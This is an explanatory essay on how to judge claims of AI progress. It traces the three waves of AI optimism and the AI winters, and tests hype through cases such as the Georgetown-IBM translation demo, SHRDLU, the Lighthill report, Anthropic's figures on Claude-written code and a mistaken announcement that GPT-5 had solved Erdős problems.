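# Judging claims of AI progress, and whether the third wave of AI optimism differs from the first two

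## The three waves of AI optimism

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as proving a theorem, diagnosing an illness or translating a letter. The field took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Since then it has had three waves of optimism, which are periods of high expectations and heavy investment. The first ran from about 1956 to 1973 and the second from about 1980 to 1988. Each was followed by an *AI winter*, a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall because expectations went unmet. The third wave began around 2012 and continues today.

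### Symbolic programs, about 1956 to 1973

Most programs of the first wave were *rule-based*, meaning that people wrote out in advance, as explicit symbols and if-then instructions, how the machine should get from a question to an answer. Early results were striking. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, proved 38 of the 52 theorems in one chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and that one of its proofs was shorter than the printed one.

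Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, thinks AI hype peaked in these years. He also thinks later writers exaggerate the hype, because Simon, in the passage around his famous sentence, lists whole classes of job in which people would keep an economic advantage.

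The first wave failed mostly because its methods could not handle larger problems. Suppose a program searches for an answer by trying sequences of steps, with ten choices at each step. It has ten thousand possible sequences to try if the answer takes four steps, and a hundred billion billion if it takes twenty. Faster hardware helps very little against this kind of growth, but Toosi and colleagues write that researchers had commonly assumed bigger problems needed only faster hardware and more memory. Official reviews in the United States (1966) and Britain (1973) were harsh, and both governments cut their support.

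The first wave also had a *neural network*, which is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 was a very simple one. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and gives one of two answers depending on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. After each wrong answer, a fixed procedure adjusts the weights slightly. After 50 attempts, Rosenblatt's machine could tell punch cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Reporting on a Navy demonstration in 1958, the *New York Times* wrote that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*).

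In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what a single layer of this sort can do. It cannot even detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. Each weight must exceed the threshold for either switch alone to produce a "yes", and the threshold must be zero or more to produce a "no" when both switches are off. But then the two weights together also exceed the threshold, so the machine wrongly outputs "yes" when both switches are on. The proof does not apply to networks with several layers, but at the time nobody had a good way to train them.

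### Expert systems, about 1980 to 1988

Funding returned around 1980 for a more modest kind of rule-based program, the *expert system*, which stores specialists' knowledge of one narrow field as if-then rules. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes the most important feature of the design, which is that the rules are separate from the "inference engine", a general routine that chains them together until they yield a conclusion. MYCIN, a Stanford system of the mid-1970s, used about 600 rules to identify the bacteria behind blood infections and recommend doses of antibiotics. Its builders worked out the rules in long interviews with medical experts.

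The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by the late 1980s, according to Toosi and colleagues. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative.

On the whole, people promised less this time than before. Muehlhauser judges, from evidence he calls mixed, that the excitement was about useful products for narrow tasks and hardly at all about *human-level AI*, a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can, about as well. In the collection of forecasts he examined, only three published predictions of anything like human-level AI date from between 1971 and 1992. He warns that the collection is probably a biased sample, so the count is only suggestive. But it fits what he found in the business press of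 the time, where even the excited articles discussed at length how hard it was to make small programs work.

Expert systems turned out to be expensive to maintain and *brittle*, meaning they failed on inputs slightly outside the range they were built for. By the end of the 1980s the second winter had set in. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to keep the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

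### The panel of 1984

The phrase "AI winter" came from within the field in the middle of this boom. At its 1984 annual conference in Austin, Texas, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), opens with the moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale, describing a worst case five years ahead. In this scenario, the Strategic Computing Initiative has collapsed because its autonomous vehicles do not roll, the Japanese government has abandoned computing, every start-up has failed, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers are hurriedly renaming their projects. He said some people were already calling this condition the "AI Winter".

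McDermott then added that he did not think the scenario very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". Retellings tend to omit this. Mitchell, for example, quotes the scenario as McDermott's warning without saying that he thought it unlikely.

The rest of the panel disagreed about the mechanism. Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought the press and the public were irrelevant and worried about big business. He said large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had read a book or two. He expected the groups to disappoint and the companies' presidents to complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon doubted that disappointment would drive anyone away. Customers might be wrong about which tasks the systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed, or how rarely a good system would make mistakes,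 but he argued that in each case they would simply end up better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among companies but thought government money would hold or grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted at worst an "AI dusk".

So most of the speakers expected something milder than what came. The transcript is good evidence that researchers saw the danger while money was still coming in, but it gives little reason to think they could tell whether it would arrive. In an exchange that looks prescient now, an audience member from a large company told Schank that his four-person AI group was already trying to drop the term "AI" to manage expectations.

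### Neural networks trained on large data, from about 2012

The third wave's method is older than the second's. Many-layered neural networks had existed since the 1970s, and Mitchell says that huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips, and better training methods made them work at scale from about 2010. Senator dates the breakthrough to 2012, in computer vision. The training resembles Rosenblatt's, on a vastly larger scale. A computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with new examples many millions of times.

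A *large language model*, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). It produces sentences, answers or computer code by adding each predicted word to the text and predicting again. Most such models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Senator compares language models with expert systems, since both are ways of getting human knowledge into a machine. In the 1980s specialists dictated that knowledge rule by rule, whereas a language model acquires it from whatever people have written on the internet. The language model gets far more knowledge this way, but nobody has vetted it, and it is stored in the network's weights, which people can hardly inspect.

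Nobody can tell what such a system can do by inspecting its weights, so researchers have to test it. They usually do this with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare systems. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, for example, consists of questions about short passages of text. Mitchell reports that by 2021 the best programs had passed the measured human score on this benchmark and several similar ones. The human scores typically came from paid online workers.

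The third wave combines the promises of the first two. Companies are selling products, as in the 1980s, and the ambitions are as general as in the 1960s. Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, has predicted that within decades computer programs "will do almost everything". No winter has followed the third wave so far. Senator counted the papers at the field's main American conference whose titles mention large language models, and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. At the 1980 conference, which was much smaller, eight titles mentioned experts or expert systems.

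### How firm the pattern is

Toosi and colleagues and Senator both use the common count of three waves and two winters. Other authors divide the history differently. Muehlhauser notes that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called roughly 1975 to 1985 the field's "boomtimes", a period that includes most of what others call the first winter. The historian Thomas Haigh denies that there was a broad winter in the 1970s, pointing out that membership of the main professional group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. Funding for the large laboratories fell in those years while the number of people interested in AI rose, so whether there was a winter depends on which of these one measures.

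Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, put 16 published illustrations of AI's summers and winters on a common scale from −10 to +10. The combined picture shows 1995 to 2010 as a winter. They object that this leaves out the wave of research from 2000 to 2010 on the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages usable by programs that reason with formal logic. They are defending their own specialty, but they seem right that AI is a changing collection of techniques, each with its own rise and fall, and that the history of the field is the sum of these overlapping curves. Neural networks alone rose in the late 1950s, sank after 1969, revived in the 1980s, faded and came back. The argument that the third wave will end in winter because the first two did rests on only two cases, and even the dates of those two are disputed.

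A more general version of the pattern is the *hype cycle*, which the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. It has five stages. An event sparks interest in a new technology (the "innovation trigger"), and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", where, Gartner says, "there's still more hype than proof". Early users then report poor performance and low returns, and the technology drops into the "trough of disillusionment". A "slope of enlightenment" follows as people work out what the technology is good for, then a "plateau of productivity" as its use becomes mainstream.

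Pitkäranta and Hyvönen explain that the shape comes from adding two curves. A bell curve represents excitement, which rises and falls, and an S-curve represents technical maturity, which grows slowly, then fast, then levels off. Including the S-curve guarantees a recovery after the trough, so the shape assumes that a technology will mature and can't be used to judge whether a given one will.

There is little evidence that technologies really behave this way. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found "incongruences" with the firm's reports. They suggest keeping the idea of hype without necessarily keeping the model. In 2024 The Economist's *Free exchange* column extended an investor's earlier analysis of Gartner's data and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the full sequence.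 Many spread without such swings, and the column estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that sceptics cannot count on a crash, nor enthusiasts on a recovery after one.

Even placing a technology on the curve is largely a matter of judgement. Senator has generative AI, which produces text and images, just approaching the peak, while Gartner's undated talk *Understanding the Hype Cycle* has it past the peak and in the trough. A difference of months may explain some of the gap, but a measuring instrument should still give more consistent results.

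### Whether it is overvalued and whether it works

Much of the argument about waves confuses two questions, whether people are giving a technology more money or attention than its returns will justify and whether it does what its makers claim. People can overinvest in a technology that works. Senator cites the internet as a technology that transformed the world after, and in spite of, the hype of the late 1990s. The companies that sold tools for building expert systems are gone, but the same kind of rule-processing became an ordinary feature of Oracle and other database software. So neither a market crash nor a record investment round is much evidence of whether language models can do a lawyer's work.

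One can check directly whether an AI system works. A sensible first step is to establish which system is claimed to do what, under which conditions, and by when. The next is to examine how the claimant showed it, since a demonstration can be staged and a discovery can involve more human help than the claimant admits. If the evidence is a score, one asks what the test measured. Then one looks at whether the system does useful work reliably for people who did not build it. A claim about the future usually extends a trend, so the next check is whether that trend is likely to hold. The last check is the forecaster's record, whether the forecaster is an optimist or a sceptic.

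Making the checks in this order saves work, because a trend line through benchmark scores is of little use if the benchmark does not measure the ability it is named for, and nobody can grade a forecaster's record without knowing what the forecasts meant. The largest claim of the third wave is that machines will do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, leaving human labour with little market value. Judging this claim (*human obsolescence*, for short) requires all of these checks.

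## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

People describe very different AI achievements in nearly the same words. The weakest claim is that a system did something once. A stronger claim is that it can do that kind of thing reliably, and a still stronger one is that it does valuable work for the people who use it. The strongest claim is that its success shows that human-level AI is near.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on how the AI company uses its language model Claude to develop later versions of Claude, contains all four kinds of claim. An engineer asked Claude to investigate a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the obscure setting behind it in about two hours, which is a claim about a single success. Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended programming problems in May 2026, which is a claim about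 reliability. In April it delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, which is a claim about valuable work. The last claim is about the future. Anthropic thinks AI systems could plausibly come to design their own successors if the trends continue, though it adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. A claim of a single success needs only a record of what happened, including what people contributed. A claim of reliability needs a success rate over a stated set of tasks, and it matters who judged the results. At Anthropic, another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded. A claim of value needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The engineer overseeing the 800 fixes estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but Anthropic offers them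 as an example of work that nobody would have done at all, so they did not save the company four years of wages. A claim that human-level AI is near needs an argument about the abilities that are still missing, which no number of bug fixes can provide.

People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for a stronger one. Muehlhauser cites Danny Hillis's recollection of visiting MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, when it was growing explosively and general-purpose intelligence seemed as if it might not be far off. By the time Hillis joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, the researchers had found that the methods behind their simple demonstrations did not carry over to larger problems.

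The claims can sometimes be established out of order. A system that finds a correct mathematical proof one time in a hundred is unreliable, but it is still useful if a computer can check proofs with little computation.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, used the term *first-step fallacy*, which he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for the mistake of treating a narrow success as a step towards human-level AI. The mistake rests on the assumption that AI research has been moving along a continuous path towards general intelligence, so that any improvement in a program, however small, counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell collects more recent cases, in which people called the chess computer Deep Blue,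 IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a first step, or at least a step, towards much more general AI.

Chess shows what can go wrong. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers believed that anyone who captured the essence of great chess would have captured the core of human thought. They overlooked the many brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing but play chess.

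But an argument that commits the fallacy can still have a true conclusion. Rosenblatt's perceptron could only sort punch cards, yet it turned out to be a first step towards today's language models, though nobody in 1958 had good grounds for knowing this. A claimed first step is more credible if the same method has since produced further advances. Deep Blue's method had not. Training a network to predict text has produced systems that translate, write programs and answer exam questions, so the charge of fallacy has less force against language models than it had against Deep Blue, although this does not settle how much further the method will go.

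### Wishful names and misleading difficulty

The first-step fallacy is the first of four that Mitchell described in 2021, and another concerns names. In 1976 Drew McDermott, who later chaired the "AI winter" panel, complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called *wishful mnemonics*. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to prove, and may mislead himself more than anyone. McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anybody that it implemented some part of understanding.

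Mitchell points out that researchers do the same with benchmarks. When programs beat the human score on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and similar tests, headlines announced that computers were becoming better than people at reading. But the tests covered only a limited kind of question, and programs could sometimes answer from statistical patterns that have little to do with reading. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, applies the same rule to later systems, arguing that someone who means that a model scored well on a particular multiple-choice test should write that, not that the model understands language.

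Another fallacy is to assume that tasks people find easy or hard are also easy or hard for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This observation is known as *Moravec's paradox*. He explained that seeing and moving have evolved over a billion years, so people do them well without noticing how much is involved, whereas deliberate reasoning is recent and less developed. If he is right, the effort a task takes people is a poor measure of how impressive a machine's performance is. DeepMind's researchers called the board game Go one of the most challenging domains, and the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades, which children play, was much harder for AI.

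The last of the four is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine could have it without a body. Mitchell cites research suggesting that people build even abstract concepts from bodily experience, and she doubts that anyone can separate intelligence from emotion and common sense. This is the weakest item on her list, because her view is a disputed theory about minds that one can reject without making an error in reasoning. Language models have also since done much intellectual work without bodies, although they learned from text written by people with bodies.

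Several of her examples are out of date. She named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as long-promised technologies that had proved much harder than expected. Conversation with a chatbot is now routine. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in a number of cities, which is real progress but far short of the ten million self-driving cars that *Business Insider* had predicted for 2020. Household robots remain rare. Charades takes acting, skill with language and a grasp of what other people are thinking. Anthropic lists the last of these, along with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, among the things AI systems once failed at and later became good at. The company gives no figures and has an interest in the matter, but the verbal side of charades is no longer a safe example of what AI cannot do. The case for Moravec's paradox is stronger for physical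 tasks.

### The Minsky quotation of 1970

A claim may also be misattributed. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach wrote that Marvin Minsky had told him a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, and would soon afterwards educate itself to the level of genius and beyond. Writers still use this prediction as a standard example of early AI hype.

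According to Muehlhauser, Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later told an interviewer that Darrach had made it up. Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that his group never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computers during his visit, and that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout the article, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could roam the moon for months without instructions from earth, when it could barely get along a straight corridor.

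This does not prove that Minsky never said it. Muehlhauser could not find the rebuttal. Minsky later claimed that his estimate at the time had been "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing such a range is from 1981. It is sensible to leave the quotation out. Anyone who wants an example of Minsky's optimism can use his 1967 sentence about solving the problem within a generation, which he published in his own book.

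### Making a prediction testable

Even an authentic prediction may be too vague to check. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, suggest first reducing it to a claim that observers could confirm or refute. Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, for example, needs no such work. But when another author predicts an "Omega point" in 2040, one has to read the paper closely to find out what would count as one.

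Some predictions that seem to rule out AI rule out very little. Bruce Edmonds argued from a mathematical theorem that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. Armstrong and Sotala note that this leaves room for a machine that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

The next step is to bring out the assumptions that the argument needs but does not state. Armstrong and Sotala use the example of the philosopher John Lucas, who argued in 1961 that machines could never equal minds. In any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic, one can construct a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". The system cannot prove the statement, so the statement is true. Lucas held that a person can see that it is true and a machine cannot. Armstrong and Sotala reply that his argument assumes a real computer program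 is more like a perfectly logical formal system than like a person, who can hold contradictory beliefs without their reasoning collapsing. Whether or not that assumption is right, stating it shows the two sides what they disagree about. Armstrong and Sotala also warn that it is easy to cheat by choosing the version of a prediction that is easiest to refute, rather than the most reasonable version that can be tested.

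In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this forecast in more definite terms and is sceptical of it. The date is easy to check, but the capability is harder, because a system might match a laureate at answering examination questions and never make a discovery worth a prize. A testable version would list the disciplines and specify how many count as "most", whether the system has to answer questions, plan experiments or produce new results, and who decides whether it has succeeded. The more of these details a forecaster leaves open, the easier it will be to declare success when the date arrives.

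### AI-written code and AI-led research

Three claims about AI inside AI companies are easy to confuse: that AI writes most of the code, that it leads much of the research, and that it speeds up the research.

The share of code written by AI depends heavily on whose code one counts. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had AI write 100% of his code. An Anthropic spokesperson gave a figure of 70% to 90% for the whole company. Microsoft's chief executive had put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025, and a study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions in a sample of American programmers' work. These figures are compatible because they have different dates and describe different groups, including one enthusiast, a company that sells the tool, and programmers in general.

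It also depends on what counts as code. In its June report, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Its leaders had been saying 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The Decoder still put "over 90" in its headline about the report. By September the share had passed 90% of "contributions", according to a filing for Anthropic's share offering described in Rai's article *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. A reader who compares that filing with the June headline will see no change, though the measured share probably rose.

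None of these percentages measures how much more work gets done. The volume of code per engineer comes closer. It was 8 times its 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and more than 45 times its 2024 level in the third. Anthropic is very unlikely to have become five times as productive in one quarter, and it had already said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the true gain.

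Part of the reason is *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and a tool makes that half eight times as fast. A ten-hour job now takes about 5 hours and 38 minutes, so she works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the tool wrote code instantly, she would only work twice as fast. People at Anthropic have met this limit in practice, because they have trouble reviewing code as quickly as Claude produces it.

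One can still infer something about productivity from the volume of code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, argues that if the lines of code are as good as they were before 2025, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Colleagues at METR disagree. In a poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was higher, at about four times what they would produce without AI. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys, and Anthropic agrees that the true gain was probably somewhat lower.

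The claim about AI leading research uses a different measure. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

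"Leads" is close to a wishful mnemonic. In ordinary English the person who leads research decides what to investigate, and at Anthropic people still mostly do that. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* already uses a stronger word, describing Claude in its opening as "directing" the work. McDermott would have replaced "leads" with its definition. The claim would then be that Claude, under supervision, does most of the work on about a quarter of the company's research. That is still a remarkable change in six months. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports another Anthropic measurement, that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

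A third question is whether AI research is going faster. In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. In September, Anthropic said that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of development. METR worked with the company on a separate study from August to late October and had access to unpublished results. METR found that progress on Anthropic's own index of test results had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The study is summarised in Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

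This fits poorly with Anthropic's finding but does not refute it, because the interval includes rates well below and well above a doubling. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow during the comparison period. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. So AI may write over 90% of a company's code and do most of the work on a quarter of its research while the company's rate of progress roughly doubles, though the size of that increase is very uncertain.

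### Underclaiming

The opposite fault is to describe a system, or its prospects, as weaker than the evidence shows. One form is the *AI effect*, in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this as a recurring pattern in the field. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems of AI, but now that machines can do them, people regard them as ordinary software.

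People sometimes have good reason to change their standards, though. Deep Blue's critics said that it had merely calculated, and they were right that chess had turned out to be a poor test of general intelligence, which researchers learned by seeing how a machine won. After such a result, a sceptic can reasonably think less of the test, but she can't reasonably deny that the machine passed it. If she writes down beforehand what would change her mind, it is much easier to tell which she is doing.

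A less obvious form is to cite the failures of old systems as evidence against new ones. Samuel Bowman, who works on language technology, objected to this in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). He thought many of his colleagues had reacted to hype by making false or misleading statements about the limits of the best systems. He gives the example of a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to the passages in a reading test, and the scores of programs at the time fell sharply. Other researchers kept citing the result as a fact about language systems in general after newer programs had become much better at resisting the trick.

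The habit has continued since Bowman's paper. In a 2024 piece against hype, Thais bases her doubts about current large language models partly on a 2019 finding that a model called BERT had relied on accidental cues in a test of argument. The finding was sound, but BERT dates from 2018 and was far smaller than the models behind the chatbots of 2024. Someone would have had to repeat the test on those models to learn anything about them.

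Sceptics, like enthusiasts, leave out the conditions of their claims. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the rule-based methods of the 1960s. Read literally, such a claim also covers today's language models, which run on digital computers but are not programmed by those methods.

Bowman's concern was partly practical. He argued that researchers who understate what systems can do lose credibility when they warn about harms from existing systems, such as bias in software that screens job applicants. In his view, they also leave people less prepared for the effects of much stronger systems.

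## Checking a demonstration or a claimed discovery

Whoever demonstrates an AI system also decides what the audience sees. This need not be dishonest, since anyone with a half-working program will show the half that works. But it makes a demonstration a poor guide to how the system does on material that somebody else has picked. Five questions help to correct for this, and it is best to ask them in order:

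1. Who chose the inputs? A program that handles its builders' sentences may fail on the first one a stranger types.
2. What help did people give? They may have picked the method, prepared the data or steered the system away from dead ends.
3. How many attempts did it take? One success in a thousand looks like a triumph if nobody sees the other 999.
4. Did anyone already know the result? If so, the system may have looked it up.
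5. Can outsiders repeat or verify it?

A good answer to the last question can partly make up for bad answers to the others. A correct proof is correct even if the system needed a million attempts and a lot of help to find it. But verifying a result doesn't show how much the system contributed, which is what claims of AI progress are usually about.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English in front of reporters. Linguists at Georgetown University had worked out the method, and IBM staff had programmed it. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and within seconds the machine printed lines such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The *New York Times* put the story on its front page.

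The operator's ignorance of Russian ruled out one kind of trick, but the builders had picked sentences that the program could handle. It had a dictionary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Each dictionary entry carried code numbers, and the rules used the codes of neighbouring words to choose between two English equivalents or to swap the order of two words, so that the Russian "general major" came out as "major general". The demonstration didn't show the audience how the program would handle a word with five meanings or a sentence that needed a seventh rule.

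Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown group, warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book into a machine and get an English one out. He also predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" machines might be translating several languages in important fields. American government agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation over the following decade.

In 1964 the agencies asked for a review, and the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported in 1966. It concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. The committee printed samples of ordinary scientific text translated by 1960s programs and invited readers to compare them with the 1954 sentences, which read better. The later translations were worse because nobody had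 chosen the text to suit the programs, not because the technology had declined. The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

ALPAC was right about the programs it examined, but funders took its report as a judgment on the whole field, and American support for machine translation nearly stopped for over a decade. In 1977 Canada began using a program called Météo to translate weather forecasts from English into French. Météo also had a small vocabulary, but it matched the one weather forecasters actually use. Software based on neural networks now translates everyday text between many languages. The committee had correctly said in 1966 that this could not be predicted, but it had not called it impossible.

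### Toy worlds

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1968 and 1970, was a much more flexible program. A user typed English sentences about coloured blocks and pyramids on a simulated table. SHRDLU could carry out an instruction to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it in a box. The program worked out which object the word "it" referred to, gave reasons for its earlier moves, and asked for clarification when a phrase fitted two pyramids.

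It could do this because the table was a *toy world*, a simplified setting in which the builder has specified every object, property and action. If a user mentioned "the red one", the program could search the complete list of objects for it. No such list exists for the things people discuss in ordinary conversation. Later attempts to extend SHRDLU to larger subjects had little success.

The published dialogue was also more selective than it looked. In a 1991 interview, Winograd said he had worked through it line by line. He said the program would probably handle a new question that closely resembled one in the dialogue. But he had never tried to make it good enough to hand to somebody else, because the pressure was to have something to demonstrate.

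Toy worlds can be useful. Physicists learn from frictionless planes, and Winograd showed that a program could use facts about a situation to interpret a sentence, which few people had managed before. But success in a toy world doesn't show that a larger world needs only a larger program of the same kind. That depends on how fast the work grows as the world grows.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

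In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge specialist in fluid dynamics who had not worked in AI, to review the field. In his 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, he wrote that discoveries had not "produced the major impact that was then promised" in any part of the field. He blamed much of this on the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in possible sequences that had caused the first wave's search programs to fail.

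If a robot has ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible plans of 5 steps and 10^20 of 20 steps. A computer that tries a billion plans a second, far more than any computer of 1973 could manage, would get through all the 5-step plans in a ten-thousandth of a second but would need over 3,000 years for the 20-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time. A flawless demonstration at 5 steps is therefore no evidence that the method will work at 20.

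Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He saw some success in practical automation, such as reading printed characters, and in computer models of the brain and of language. He thought the third part, work meant to connect the other two, had failed, especially the building of general-purpose robots. He expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, the models would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the third part.

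The Council published the report with comments from other scientists, and in May 1973 Lighthill debated three of his critics at the Royal Institution in London. One of them, John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, replied that researchers had known about the explosion from the start and that much of their work was on ways to get around it. They usually use a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb for discarding unpromising choices. If a heuristic leaves three of the ten actions at each step, a 20-step plan has about 3.5 billion possible sequences, and the computer above can check them in 3.5 seconds instead of 3,000 years. So the explosion limits blind search, but whether it limits AI depends on whether programs can get good heuristics.

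Lighthill argued that programs had escaped the combinatorial explosion only where people had supplied detailed knowledge of one narrow field, so their success depended on that knowledge and did not carry over to other fields. In his view, a program could not be both general and fast. This was a fair description of the programs of 1973, and the expert systems of the next decade largely fit it too. But he wrongly assumed that people would always have to supply the knowledge. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, used a neural network to pick a few promising moves from around 250 legal ones, and it had learned to do this from recorded games and from playing against itself.

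Other critics attacked Lighthill's classification. McCarthy and the psychologist Stuart Sutherland held that the study of intelligent behaviour was a science in its own right, so Lighthill was wrong to judge it only by its use to engineers or biologists. Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought that AI's main value lay in what it could teach psychologists, and used his comment to propose the name "cognitive science". Donald Michie's group in Edinburgh had a robot, Freddy, that could put together a wooden toy car from a heap of parts. This was an achievement in the area Lighthill had dismissed, though the group had first shown Freddy each part.

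The British government ended its support for AI research at most universities, and only a few groups, including the one in Edinburgh, carried on. The government based this decision on the report, but the report may not have been the only cause, because the Council had asked for the review partly because of bitter quarrels inside the Edinburgh department. The government resumed large-scale funding in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme, a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

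### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left behind many hundreds of unsolved problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom then explained that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers who had repeated the claim admitted the mistake.

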